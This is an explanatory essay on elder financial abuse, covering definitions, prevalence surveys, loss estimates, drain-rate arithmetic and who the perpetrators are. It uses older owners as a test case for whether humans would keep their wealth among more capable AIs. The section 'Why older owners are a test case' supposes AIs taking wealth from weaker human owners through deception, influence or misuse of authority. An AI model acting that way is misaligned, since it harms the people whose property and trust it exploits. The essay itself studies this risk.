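# Elder Financial Abuse as Evidence on Whether Cognitively Weaker Owners Keep Their Wealth

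## What is elder financial abuse, and why compare it with human ownership among AIs?

Elder financial abuse is the illegal or improper use of an older person's money, property or assets. Examples include a grandson who empties his grandmother's savings with a borrowed bank card, a carer who bullies a patient into making a new will, and a caller who poses as the bank's fraud department and persuades a pensioner to "move her money to safety". Researchers and health agencies usually treat it as one form of elder abuse, alongside physical, sexual and psychological abuse and neglect, and they commonly define older people as those aged 60 and over.

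### Two branches, several definitions

Elder financial abuse takes two forms. The first is financial exploitation by a trusted person, meaning a relative, friend, carer, adviser or legal representative. The second is fraud by strangers, the ordinary scam, which is committed by someone the victim did not know before the first contact. A man who courts a widow online for eight months before asking her for money therefore counts as a stranger, even if she trusts him by then.

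The US Treasury makes nearly the same distinction. Its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspected crime, divides "elder financial exploitation" into elder theft and elder scams. In elder theft, a trusted person steals the victim's assets, funds or income. In elder scams, the victim sends money to a stranger or impostor for a promised benefit that never arrives. About four in five of the bank reports FinCEN analysed for 2022–23 involved scams.

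Other bodies treat scams by strangers differently. *Definitions, Types of Elder Mistreatment, Related Harms, and Prevalence*, from the National Center on Elder Abuse, a US resource centre, defines financial abuse in much the same words as the Treasury. But it covers frauds and scams under a separate heading, as something strangers typically do. The World Health Organization's *Abuse of older people* (2024) goes further and restricts elder abuse of every kind to relationships with "an expectation of trust". By that standard, the fake fraud department has not committed elder abuse, however much it takes from the victim.

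Definitions also disagree about whether the act has to be illegal. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Interagency Statement on Elder Financial Exploitation* describes a joint statement from December 2024 in which US financial regulators limited the term to the "illegal use" of an older adult's funds for someone unauthorised. The Elder Justice Act of 2009 is broader and covers any "fraudulent or otherwise illegal, unauthorized, or improper" act, including those that cut an older person off from her own assets even where nobody profits. If a daughter starts paying herself a generous wage from her mother's account for care she had promised to give for nothing, that may well be improper, but a prosecutor might still find no crime in it.

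The definition of elder financial abuse determines what a survey counts. The National Center on Elder Abuse notes that no definition is universally accepted, that state laws differ, and that this inconsistency makes trends hard to identify. Two careful researchers can study the same town and publish very different totals if one uses the WHO's definition and the other uses the Treasury's. The broad definition is the right one for studying whether older people keep their wealth, because they have lost the money no matter who took it.

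### Legal title and control

Legal title is ownership as the law records it, while control is the practical ability to decide what happens to an asset. Most adults control the assets they hold title to, but an owner can lose control without any paperwork while still holding title.

An 84-year-old widow might own her house outright and have a savings account. Since her hip operation, her son has done the shopping with her card. He knows the PIN, opens her post, and set up her online banking with a password she has never used. She still legally owns the house and the account, but in practice he now decides where the money goes. This helps her if he is honest, but he could also use her savings to pay his own car loan, and she would lose money even though the account was still in her name.

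Handing over some control of money is common, and most people who take it on seem to find the experience decent. *Financial Decision‐Making, Financial Literacy, and Cognitive Function* (Htun, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of 1,440 Australians aged 60 to 66. About 22% had made a financial decision for someone else in the previous five or six years, usually for a parent, and 67% of these decisions were made under a continuing legal authority. Most disagreed that the role had been stressful or had brought them into conflict with others. The parents' views are missing, however, and the sample was well educated and fairly well off. Respondents also rarely made their own big decisions without others. Only 8% of those who had faced one had involved nobody else, while three quarters had involved a spouse and about 30% a financial adviser.

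The law allows someone else to control a person's property while that person still owns it. With a power of attorney, the owner authorises another person, called the agent, to act for them. A durable power of attorney stays valid after the owner loses mental capacity. Older people sign one for that reason, but it also means the agent may go on acting when the owner can no longer check the accounts. A guardian, called a conservator in some places, gets the authority from a court after a judge finds the owner unable to manage their own affairs.

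Undue influence is pressure or manipulation, usually by a trusted person, that replaces the owner's judgment with the influencer's. It can happen without any transfer of authority. The owner signs the cheque or the deed herself, so the document looks the same as it would if the decision had been her own.

In the United States, people can report suspected abuse to the police, but some of what researchers know comes through two other channels. The first is Adult Protective Services, the state and local agencies that investigate abuse of vulnerable adults. Some states require banks to report suspected exploitation to these agencies or to another authority, and in other states banks may be able to report it voluntarily. The second is the suspicious activity report, which a financial institution files confidentially with the Treasury when it suspects a crime. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook,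 federal law forbids the bank to tell anyone involved in the transaction that it has filed a report. This would include the customer whose money is at stake, although staff may still warn her about the payment itself.

### How ability with money changes with age

Handling money draws on several mental abilities, which age at different rates. Psychologists distinguish fluid abilities, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ones, which consist of words, facts and well-practised skills. *Processing speed moderates the relationship between age and crystallized intelligence* summarises research finding that speed of thought falls in a nearly straight line from early adulthood, memory and reasoning decline at an accelerating pace, and vocabulary grows until the sixties. In *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, Kaufman (2021) drew on about a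 century of intelligence testing to argue that crystallised abilities also decline in old age.

This decline is part of normal ageing in people with no diagnosis, and test scores probably exaggerate its effect on daily life. The National Academies' *Cognitive Aging* (2015) notes that older adults often stay highly competent at everyday tasks, because expertise and cues in their surroundings make up for what they have lost. Even very old people do not all decline steeply. *Longitudinal changes in global and domain specific cognitive function in the very‐old* used data from the Newcastle 85+ Study, which followed people in England from the age of 85. It reported fairly stable cognition among those with no impairment or only a mild one, and marked decline among those with severe impairment or dementia.

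Whether money skills follow the fluid pattern or the crystallised one depends on what a researcher measures. *The Age of Reason* (Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues, 2007) found that, across ten financial markets, middle-aged adults borrowed at lower interest rates and paid fewer fees than younger or older ones, and that the quality of choices peaked at around age 53. But the study compared different people at one point in time, and a 75-year-old grew up in a different era from a 50-year-old. The researchers acknowledge that their pattern therefore mixes the effects of age and birth year.

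Best and Mooney (2025), in *Age Related Change in Financial Literacy*, avoided part of this problem by following the same people over time. In seven surveys over 17 years, 564 members of a US panel answered three standard questions on financial knowledge. Scores rose among younger adults, held steady through middle and late adulthood, and fell only among the oldest. Practice may explain some of the steadiness, since people tend to do better on questions they have seen before. The two findings are still compatible, because people could easily remember what compound interest is after losing the ability to compare four loan offers under time pressure, which is the ability they need when a swindler gives them ten minutes to decide.

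People are also poor judges of their own financial ability. In the Australian survey, Htun and colleagues found that tested financial knowledge was associated with performance on all nine cognitive tests, while self-rated knowledge was associated with none. Participants rated their knowledge 5 out of 7 on average, yet only 27% could say how bond prices respond to interest rates. A single survey of people in their early sixties cannot show how confidence changes as ability fades, but earlier studies reviewed in *Financial capability and economic well-being of older Americans* suggest that older adults' confidence in their financial decisions tends to stay level while their tested knowledge declines, which would leave them little reason to ask for help.

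Cognitive decline can also come from disease, which is distinct from ageing. *Cohort Profile Update*, which describes a Northern Irish ageing study, defines dementia as changes in memory and thinking caused by neurodegenerative disease, mostly Alzheimer's, that typically worsen until the person can no longer carry out everyday activities. Mild cognitive impairment is a measurable decline in memory or thinking that does not yet prevent independent living, though people with it are more likely to develop dementia later.

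Managing money seems to be one of the everyday tasks that mild cognitive impairment can already interfere with. The review *Let Us Talk Money* includes a US study of 394 people with a form of the condition that affects memory. Of these, 33.8% had trouble writing cheques, paying bills or balancing a chequebook, compared with 88.1% of people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 2.2% of healthy volunteers. For tax records and business papers, the shares were 42.9% in the mildly impaired group and 1.7% among the healthy volunteers. Relatives or friends reported on the patients, but the healthy volunteers reported on themselves and may have overlooked their own mistakes. That may have widened the gap, but it does not explain all of it. Another review, *Mild cognitive impairment and deficits in instrumental activities of daily living*, found three studies that tested participants on actual financial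 tasks, and in all three the people with mild impairment did worse overall than healthy controls.

Most older people have neither dementia nor mild cognitive impairment. In a nationally representative US study of nearly 3,500 people, described in Columbia University's *One in 10 Older Americans Has Dementia*, almost 10% of those aged 65 and over had dementia and another 22% had mild cognitive impairment. A newer study from Northern Ireland, *Methodological adaptations for applying the Harmonised Cognitive Assessment Protocol diagnostic algorithm*, adapted the same method for 1,037 people and classified 6.2% as having dementia and 15.8% as having mild impairment.

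Dementia becomes much more common with age. It affected 3% of Americans aged 65 to 69 and 35% of those aged 90 and over. Agarwal and colleagues reported in the 2009 version of their paper that about half of people in their eighties have either dementia or a lesser diagnosed impairment. Almost two thirds of dementia cases worldwide are undiagnosed, according to *Cohort Profile Update*, though the share varies widely between regions. So many owners still have full legal powers while their judgment is failing, without their banks knowing.

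### Why older owners are a test case

Elder financial abuse is relevant to artificial intelligence because humans may one day have to live on what they own in an economy run by more capable AIs, which raises the question of whether ownership will protect them. If machines come to do nearly all the work, people can no longer live on wages. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) argued that human income would then have to come from assets such as stock, patents and real estate, and that people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. He thought it reasonable to hope that the new workforce would leave human owners in peace, much as societies today leave their retirees in peace.

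Nobody can observe an economy in which humans own wealth among more capable AIs, but older owners are in a similar position in some ways. They are often the weaker party, dealing every week with relatives, advisers and strangers who think faster and sometimes know far more. Their houses, pensions and savings are worth taking. They also live under working courts, which punish theft and can set aside a contract obtained through undue influence.

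Elder financial abuse is a useful comparison because retirees in a rich democracy vote and have the law formally on their side. If they still lose wealth to sharper counterparties, hostile law is not the explanation. In many of the best-known episodes of weak owners losing their property, such as the dispossession of indigenous peoples, the law was against the owners, so it is hard to tell how much they lost because they were outmatched in bargaining.

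The comparison is far from exact. The cognitive gap between a slightly forgetful 80-year-old and her nephew is much smaller than the imagined gap between humans and AIs. Many victims are also ill, lonely or dependent on the person who robs them, which could matter more than how quickly they think.

The elder record is evidence about extraction, which means taking wealth from individual owners by deception, influence or misuse of authority while property law stays in force. Expropriation is taking the property of a whole group by force or by changing the law, as a government would if it cancelled the pensions of everyone over 75. The whole group would see that coming and could fight it together. Extraction happens to one household at a time, often in private, and leaves behind a signature or a valid power of attorney. Hanson's example of retirees is reassuring mainly about expropriation. A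 country can go a century without seizing anyone's pension while its older citizens lose money every year to people they trusted or people who telephoned. The people who take this money have no reason to oppose property law, since a man who has talked a widow into signing over her house needs the land registry to honour the deed.

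## How common is it, and what share of older people's wealth is taken?

In a typical year, around one older person in twenty reports losing money to someone they trusted, and a similar share reports losing it to a stranger. The sums are large in dollars but small relative to older people's wealth. Estimates of the full cost in the United States range from about 0.01% to 0.12% of that wealth a year. Few surveys measure the losses well, so the dollar figures come from complaints, bank reports and official guesswork, which do not all cover the same crimes.

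### What the surveys find

The widest review, *Elder abuse prevalence in community settings* (Yon, Mikton and colleagues, 2017), pooled 52 studies from 28 countries that measured abuse in the past year among people aged 60 and over living in the community. It estimated the rate of financial abuse at 6.8% (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 9.2%). Only psychological abuse was more common.

The figure is less certain than that interval suggests, because results varied considerably across the underlying studies. The rate for all kinds of abuse combined depended on sample size, the country's income level and how researchers collected the data. A later review by the same team covered only older women and found a financial abuse rate of 3.8%, according to the National Center on Elder Abuse. The 2017 review had found no link between gender and abuse overall, so the lower rate may reflect which studies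 were included more than any difference between women and men.

Surveys of elder abuse mostly cover abuse by people the victim had reason to trust, so they miss much of the fraud by strangers. To fill that gap, *Prevalence of Elder Financial Fraud and Scams in the United States* (Burnes, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) pooled 12 US studies with 41,711 participants. Every study had to use a random sample of a state or the whole country and get its answers directly from older people. About 5.4% of participants, or one in 18, had fallen for a fraud or scam in the past year.

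The wording of the questions made a large difference. Studies that described particular scams and asked about each one found a rate of 7.1%, while those that asked a single general question found 3.6%. A woman who paid $400 for a worthless computer repair might say no when asked whether she has been a victim of fraud, but yes when asked whether she has ever paid for technical support that turned out to be fake.

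When Burnes and colleagues included studies covering periods of up to five years, the rate rose only slightly, to 5.6%. If scammers defrauded a different 5% of people each year, the rate over longer periods should have been much higher. The same people may lose money repeatedly, or the longer-period studies may have used cruder questions. But it seems likely that many people forget a loss from four years ago or prefer not to count it.

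The National Elder Mistreatment Study, a US telephone survey, asked the same people about financial abuse by family members and by strangers. The National Center on Elder Abuse gives the results as 5.2% for family members and 6.5% for strangers. Adding the two would overstate the total, since some respondents will have suffered both.

Other surveys found much less. In a random sample of 4,156 people aged 60 and over in New York State, 2.7% reported financial exploitation in the past year and 4.7% reported it at some point in their lives. The questionnaire asked about theft or misuse of money and property, pressure to give up property or rights, impersonation to obtain property or services, and two kinds of failure by others to contribute or help. Such detailed questions might be expected to raise the rate, but someone who had put her savings into a fake investment scheme might not have found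 her experience among them.

The lowest rate comes from the federal government's crime survey. The National Institute of Justice's *Examining Financial Fraud Against Older Adults* (2024) analyses fraud questions that about 51,200 adults answered in late 2017. Of those aged 60 and over, 1.33%, or about 930,000 people, had suffered fraud in the previous 12 months. The rate for younger adults was 1.21%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

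The crime survey counted people as victims only if they had lost money through one of seven types of fraud and had not got it back. It left out identity theft. Because it excluded people who were refunded, the survey is a poor measure of how often older people are tricked, but it is arguably a better measure than the others of how often fraud leaves them poorer.

Fraud may also be getting more common. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the Health and Retirement Study, a US panel that recruits people in their fifties and follows them into old age. In 2008, 5.0% of 6,920 respondents said they had been a victim of fraud in the past five years, compared with 10.2% of 4,380 in 2022.

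This preprint's outcome rests on one vague yes-or-no question, and the researchers warn that some respondents may have counted attempts that failed. That could matter a lot, because attempts are far more common than losses. The National Institute of Justice cites a 2016 finding from the same panel that 34.8% of people aged 50 and over had been targeted by, or fallen victim to, a fraud or investment scam within five years. In *Financial Fraud among Older Americans*, which also uses the panel, nearly 5% reported investment fraud and 4% reported a prize or lottery scam, but 30% said someone had used, or tried to use, their accounts without permission. Scam texts and calls may have become so routine by 2022 that more people answered yes without having lost anything.

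A yearly rate of about 5% for each form of abuse seems a fair reading of the pooled studies. The share of people who end up permanently poorer is probably lower.

### The people surveys leave out

Most of these surveys include only people who live at home and can follow an interview. The "one in 18" estimate from Burnes and colleagues applies to cognitively intact adults living in the community, and the New York study had the same restriction. Researchers have practical reasons for this, since a person with advanced dementia may be unable to consent or to remember what happened. But it limits what the surveys can show about whether cognitively weaker owners keep their wealth, because the weakest owners are excluded.

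The gap almost certainly lowers the estimates. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* repeats the figure of one in 18 and adds that researchers believe the rate is much higher once people with cognitive impairment are included, though this is an expert judgment rather than a measurement.

Care homes provide some direct evidence. *The prevalence of elder abuse in institutional settings* (Yon, Ramiro-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2018) found only nine usable studies of abuse in institutions anywhere. The National Center on Elder Abuse reports that in a review of residents' own accounts, 13.8% had experienced financial abuse, about twice the pooled rate for people living in the community. The true rate may be higher, since the residents who could answer questions were presumably among the healthier ones.

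A simple calculation shows roughly how large the bias could be. In the national US study described earlier, about 32% of people aged 65 and over had either dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Suppose the surveys' 5.4% fraud rate holds for everyone else and impaired people suffer fraud at twice that rate. The overall rate would then be 0.68 × 5.4% + 0.32 × 10.8%, or about 7.1%. It would double only if impaired people faced roughly four times everyone else's risk. The real correction may be smaller, because many people with mild impairment can get through an interview and are already in the samples.

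Besides excluding some people, surveys miss thefts that the owner doesn't know about. Other errors inflate the count, as when people report failed attempts or mistakenly place an old incident in the past year. On balance the surveys probably undercount, as Burnes and colleagues say of their own figure.

### What the dollar totals count

The best-known American total comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025, people aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints and reported losses of $7.748 billion.

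The FBI's own summary says that older people's losses rose 59% in 2025, while their complaints rose 37%. *New FBI Report*, from AARP, the US membership organisation for older people, puts the rise in losses at about 60%. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts it at 37%, which matches the FBI's figure for complaints. A 59% rise implies losses of about $4.9 billion in 2024, and a 37% rise from there would have brought the 2025 total to only $6.7 billion.

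The FBI total both undercounts and overcounts older people's losses. It covers only internet crime, so it would exclude a grandson's unauthorized use of his grandparent's bank card. About 22% of all complaints gave no age, and some of the roughly $4.2 billion in losses they reported must have been older people's. But $568 million of the losses in the 60-and-over group came from business email compromise, in which criminals use a hijacked or faked email account to redirect payments. The FBI notes that an older person filing such a complaint may be filing it for a company.

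Losses in the FBI data rise steeply with age. The average loss per complaint was about $5,000 for people in their twenties, $18,000 for people in their forties, and $38,500 for those aged 60 and over. The 2017 crime survey found that older and younger adults fall victim about equally often, so part of the explanation is probably that older people have more to lose.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, collects reports of online and offline scams. Its data overlap with the FBI's, as AARP points out, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice. According to IBTimes UK's *Older Americans Report $3B Lost to Fraud in 2025*, people aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion in 2025, up from $2.4 billion in 2024 and $600 million in 2020. After allowing for unreported fraud, the FTC estimated the true cost for 2025 at between $13.3 billion and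 $119.5 billion.

The top of that range is nine times the bottom because so little is known about unreported fraud. The low estimate implies that victims report about 23 cents of every dollar they lose, and the high one implies about 2.5 cents. Which is closer depends mainly on whether people who lose a lot are more likely to report it. They were in the 2017 crime survey, where the National Institute of Justice found that 47% of older victims who had lost more than $1,270 told the police, compared with 13% of those who had lost less.

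This makes the high estimate look doubtful. Most of the money is in the largest losses, so assuming that they go unreported as often as $200 losses would exaggerate the total. Still, the true figure is probably above the FTC's minimum. Losses reported to the FBI alone come to more than half of that minimum, and they exclude offline fraud.

Complaint data also have missing ages. According to AARP, consumers of all ages reported $15.9 billion in losses to the FTC in 2025, of which people aged 50 and over accounted for $4.3 billion and younger adults for $2.3 billion. The remaining $9.3 billion apparently came from reports without an age. Complaint systems have an advantage over surveys because someone else can complain on the victim's behalf. Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* says that about 17% of FTC reports concerning people aged 80 and over came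 from another person.

The US Treasury's figure of $27 billion is the value of the suspicious activity that financial institutions described in 155,415 reports to FinCEN between June 2022 and June 2023, an average of about $174,000 per report. It is not a measure of money lost, because a bank's suspicion may be wrong or the bank may have stopped the payment. But it includes theft by relatives and carers, which the FBI and FTC totals barely cover. Filings rose from about 13,000 a month in that period to nearly 16,000 a month over the next seven months, though banks may just have become more willing to report.

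AARP estimates that financial exploitation of every kind costs older people $28.3 billion a year nationally, a figure cited by Leguizamon and colleagues. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* also cites AARP, but for a cost of just over $8 billion, which covers only fraud by strangers. If both figures come from the same accounting, people the victims knew take about $20 billion a year.

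AARP's total of $28.3 billion and the Treasury's total of $27 billion are probably close only by coincidence, so neither confirms the other. Most of AARP's total would be money taken by people the victim knew, whereas about four in five of the Treasury's reports concern scams.

Surveys can also produce dollar figures, but they are bad at catching large losses. A National Institute of Justice article puts older victims' losses in 2017 at nearly $1.2 billion, but also quotes a figure of more than $36 billion a year from the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. The survey behind the lower figure found too few cases of investment fraud to analyse separately, and its analysts capped very large amounts to protect respondents' privacy. Investment fraud made up 45% of older people's losses in the FBI's 2025 data, so a survey that records few cases of it will miss much of the money.

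No official body has reconciled these numbers. In April 2025 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FBI, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau agree on a definition of scams and produce one estimate of how many consumers they affect. The FBI and the FTC raised concerns, including that their legal mandates differ, but the GAO has kept the recommendations open.

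### The drain rate

The drain rate is the wealth lost to abuse in a year as a share of the wealth held by the group at risk. Older Americans' wealth can be estimated from the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, which divide household wealth by age group and generation. None of the age bands starts at 60, but the baby boomers and the generations before them had all reached that age by the end of 2024. Their combined wealth was roughly $100 trillion. If the true figure were $80 trillion, every rate in the table would rise by a quarter, which would not change the conclusion.

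| Estimate of losses | Amount in a year | Share of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the FTC in 2025, from IBTimes UK | $3 billion | 0.003% |
| Reported to the FBI in 2025 | $7.7 billion | 0.008% |
| FTC's low estimate for 2025, from IBTimes UK | $13.3 billion | 0.013% |
| Suspicious activity reported to FinCEN, 2022–23 | $27 billion | 0.027% |
| AARP's estimate, cited by Leguizamon and colleagues | $28.3 billion | 0.028% |
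| FTC's high estimate for 2025, from IBTimes UK | $119.5 billion | 0.12% |

For comparison, suppose a mix of shares, bonds and property earns 4% a year after inflation. Even the highest drain rate is about a thirtieth of that. To cancel the return, abuse would have to cost older Americans $4 trillion a year.

The effect over time follows from a compounding formula:

W(t) = W(0)(1 + r − d)^t

Here W(0) is starting wealth, W(t) is wealth after t years, r is the yearly return and d is the drain rate. Wealth grows when r is larger than d.

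An owner who starts with $500,000 and earns 4% a year has about $1,096,000 after 20 years if there is no abuse. If abuse takes 0.12% of her wealth a year, the highest rate estimated, her money grows by 3.88% a year and reaches about $1,071,000, which is about $25,000, or 2.3%, less. At the FTC's low estimate, the difference is less than $3,000.

The formula ignores the fact that retirees usually spend some of their returns. An owner who spends the full 4% every year has nothing left to offset the drain, but at 0.12% a year, her capital shrinks by only about $12,000 out of $500,000 over two decades.

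These rates may understate the risk for several reasons. One is that the drain rate may rise. Losses reported to the FTC rose fivefold between 2020 and 2025, though some of that increase may reflect better reporting. If the highest drain rate also rose fivefold, to 0.6%, the owner in the example would finish about 11% poorer than she would have without any abuse.

Dividing losses by total wealth can also make the drain rate look too low, because wealth is very unevenly distributed and the people who own most of it may not be the people who lose most to abuse. If everyone outside the richest tenth held a third of the $100 trillion and suffered all of the losses, their drain rate would be three times as high, or 0.36% on the FTC's highest estimate. That is still well below an ordinary return on capital.

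The loss totals also leave out most of what older people lose through bad but lawful deals. If an adviser steers a client into a fund that charges 1% a year more than a comparable one, the extra fee is about eight times the highest drain rate in the table. The adviser may well have broken no law, and the client is unlikely to report him. So the drain rate measures recognisable abuse, and the total that older people lose to sharper counterparties could be considerably higher.

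### Ruin behind a small average

Most people lose nothing, many victims lose a little, and a few lose nearly everything. In the 2017 crime survey, the National Institute of Justice found that older victims lost $1,270 on average, but the median loss was $200. The formula treats a group as if every member lost the same small fraction each year.

The losses reported to the FTC are even more concentrated in a few large cases. The median loss among people aged 60 and over was about $900 in 2025, according to Money Talks News, and $2,000 among those aged 80 and over. But the 6% of reports with losses of $100,000 or more accounted for 70% of the money, which works out at an average of about $310,000 each. There were 6,769 of these reports, up from 1,136 in 2020. In 2025, 12,444 older people reported losses above $100,000 to the FBI.

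If 1,000 retired owners have $500,000 each, a drain rate of 0.12% means the group loses $600,000 in a year. The same rate could mean that each owner loses $600, which few would notice, or that one owner loses everything, another loses $100,000, and the other 998 lose nothing. If the second pattern repeated every year with new victims, after two decades about 20 of the 1,000 would be destitute and another 20 would have lost a fifth of their savings, while the group's total wealth went on growing.

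Small losses can also seriously harm people with little money. A $900 loss could easily be a month's rent, even though it makes no visible difference to a national drain rate. In the New York survey, people living in poverty were about 1.7 times as likely as others to report exploitation in the past year.

Older victims also have less time to recover. A 75-year-old whose wealth falls from $500,000 to $200,000 would need more than 23 years at a 4% annual return to rebuild it, even if she spent none of it.

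## Who takes the money?

Relatives, especially adult children, account for most of the financial exploitation that older people describe in surveys. Strangers account for most of the complaints to the FBI and most of the suspicious activity that banks now report. Each source misses some kinds of perpetrator almost completely, so any ranking of perpetrators depends on where the cases came from.

### Why the sources disagree

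In the New York State survey described earlier, *Financial Exploitation of Older Adults* (Peterson, Burnes and colleagues, 2014), the perpetrator was a family member in 57.9% of cases, most often an adult child, according to Medical Xpress (2014). Friends and neighbours made up 16.9% and paid home aides 14.9%. These shares are approximate because fewer than 200 participants had ever suffered exploitation. The survey also probably missed some investment fraud, which would inflate the relatives' share.

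The FBI's data, by contrast, tend to miss theft by relatives, because they cover only internet crime. Its complaint centre, IC3, lists the ten costliest types of crime for 2025, from investment fraud to card and cheque fraud, and none of them is theft by a relative. Even a mother whose daughter drained her account online would have to report her daughter to the FBI for the loss to be counted.

Financial institutions can see both theft by strangers and theft by people the victim knows. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, studied more than 180,000 suspicious activity reports that these institutions filed about older customers between April 2013 and December 2017. The reports involved about $6 billion in losses and attempted thefts, according to the CFPB's *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2019). CFPB analysts also read the narratives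 in a random sample of 1,051 reports and coded who the suspect was. They presented the results in a webinar, *Elder Financial Exploitation Suspicious Activity Report, Issues and Trends* (2019). The suspect was a stranger in about half of the reports and someone the older person knew in 36%, including a relative in 25% of all reports. Another 14% had too little information to tell.

These shares differ greatly by type of firm. People the customer knew made up 66% of suspects in reports from banks and credit unions, but only 2% in reports from money services businesses, which mostly send transfers. Bank staff can see years of a customer's spending and may know her son by sight, while a transfer clerk sees one payment to a man in another country.

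The mix of firms filing reports also changed. Money services businesses filed 15% of the reports in 2013 and 58% in 2017. During that period, federal agencies brought cases against large transfer firms for failing to file such reports, among other things. If the 66% and 2% had stayed constant, this change in mix would have cut the share of reports naming a known person from about 52% to about 24%, leaving other filers aside, even with no change in who was stealing.

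Adult Protective Services cases, like the New York survey, mostly involve relatives. An investigator can visit a son who lives with his mother but can do little about a scam call centre abroad. Referrals probably add to the imbalance, because banks report suspicions to these agencies or the police far more often than money transfer firms do.

The earlier finding that about four in five reports involved scams comes from FinCEN's *Elder Financial Exploitation*, the Treasury's analysis of reports from 2022–23. FinCEN warns that scams are not necessarily more common than theft, since institutions may detect theft less often. The scam category is also broad. Its most common type is account takeover, in which someone gets into the victim's account and moves money without permission. A bank could mistake a grandson who guessed the password for a hacker, so some cases attributed to strangers may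 involve relatives.

Surveys that ask about both strangers and family are the best guide to the number of victims. The National Elder Mistreatment Study found only slightly more financial abuse by strangers than by family, so the two groups seem to have similar numbers of victims. However, its family figure leaves out friends and advisers.

### Losses by relationship

In the CFPB's sample, people the victim knew took about three times as much per case as strangers did. The largest losses involved fiduciaries, people with legal authority to manage someone else's money, such as guardians, trustees and agents under a power of attorney.

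| Suspect | Share of reports | Reports with a loss to the older person | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | about 50% | 75% | $17,000 | $8,500 |
| Anyone the victim knew | 36% | 79% | $50,200 | $23,200 |
| Relative | 25% | 82% | $42,700 | $24,900 |
| Carer outside the family | not stated | 76% | $57,800 | $21,800 |
| Fiduciary | 7% | 88% | $83,600 | $33,800 |

The rows overlap. For example, a daughter who holds her father's power of attorney is both a relative and a fiduciary. The averages use only the reports in which the older person lost the entire amount, and these were less than half the sample. For fiduciaries, that probably leaves a few dozen cases. Reporting rules also widen the gap between strangers and known persons. Banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, but the threshold for transfer firms is $2,000, so the stranger cases include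 more small losses.

The table still allows a rough estimate of who took most of the money. For every report filed, strangers took about 0.50 × 0.75 × $17,000, or $6,400, and people the victim knew took about 0.36 × 0.79 × $50,200, or $14,300. By this estimate, people the victim knew took about 69% of the money. AARP's estimate gives a similar split. According to NASGA (2024), a group that campaigns against abuse by guardians, people the victim knew took $20.3 billion, or 72% of AARP's yearly total.

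FinCEN's two analyses of bank reports, however, appear to show that scams have overtaken theft in the average amount reported. In filings from 2013 to 2019, the average for theft was more than double the average for scams. In 2022–23, the average scam report involved $129,483 and the average theft report $98,863, with medians of $33,499 and $23,762. These amounts include failed attempts, so they are not comparable with the CFPB's losses.

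Part of the reversal may again come from who filed the reports. Banks submitted 72% of them in 2022–23 and money services businesses only 15%, and scammers can take more money through a bank account than through a transfer counter. Scams have probably also become more lucrative. HousingWire reports that investment fraud alone cost older people who complained to the FBI $3.52 billion in 2025.

### Relatives, friends and paid carers

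Adult children committed nearly 40% of the thefts that FinCEN reviewed for 2022–23. They tended to live near the parent, even when they stole through a digital payment system. The next largest group was paid carers, including nurses, home aides and staff at rehabilitation centres. Neighbours committed very few of the thefts.

In the New York survey, however, friends and neighbours ranked above paid aides. The difference may come from the size of the thefts. A victim may remember an $800 loan that a neighbour never repaid when an interviewer calls, but her bank has no reason to notice it. The CFPB groups friends and neighbours with other people the victim knew and gives no separate loss figure for them.

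Older people who need someone to shop and cook for them often have to give that person some access to their money, as Medical Xpress points out in its account of the New York study. FinCEN also found carers who had their clients' chequebooks or banking details. A paid carer may have as much access to the money as a daughter does, after knowing the client for only a few weeks.

Adult children do much of the helping, so they would make up a large share of perpetrators even if very few of them stole. Their large share of cases therefore does not mean that a typical child is dangerous. To compare the risk from a daughter with the risk from a hired aide, researchers would need to know how many of each handle an older person's money, which the case counts do not include.

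### Financial advisers

Advisers also accounted for a negligible number of FinCEN's theft reports, but bank reports are a poor way to detect abuse by advisers. If an adviser puts a client into an unsuitable product, the bank sees an ordinary investment, probably with the client's signature on the form.

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, instead used disciplinary records from a database of every US financial adviser from 2005 to 2015, about 1.2 million people. The records came from BrokerCheck, a public register run by FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body (PLANADVISER, *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*). About 7% of advisers had a misconduct record, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%.

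Roughly a third of the advisers with a record of misconduct were repeat offenders. In a 2016 version of the paper, Egan and colleagues calculated that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found work in financial services again within a year. If the advisers who kept their jobs all stayed in the industry, about 72% of offenders were still working in it a year later.

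Adviser misconduct was concentrated in counties with elderly populations, low education and high incomes. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms in effect specialise in misconduct and sell to unsophisticated customers, while others use a clean reputation to attract sophisticated ones. This fits the idea that older clients are easier targets, but the finding is at the county level, so the clients who lost money in an elderly county may not have been elderly. Counties with many well-off retirees also have more savings for advisers to mishandle.

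The 7% figure covers misconduct towards clients of all ages, and that misconduct can be much less serious than theft. The figure also leaves out advisers whose fees are high but legal, and those whose clients never realise that anything went wrong, so it doesn't measure the share of advisers who exploit older people.

### Lawyers and guardians

A lawyer may hold a client's money, draft her will and act under her power of attorney, which gives a dishonest lawyer easy access to her wealth. There seems to be no reliable figure for lawyers' share of cases or for the typical loss, so the evidence is mostly individual scandals. The trade magazine Financial Advisor reported that Senator Susan Collins told a Senate hearing about an attorney in Maine who took nearly $500,000 from two elderly women over several years.

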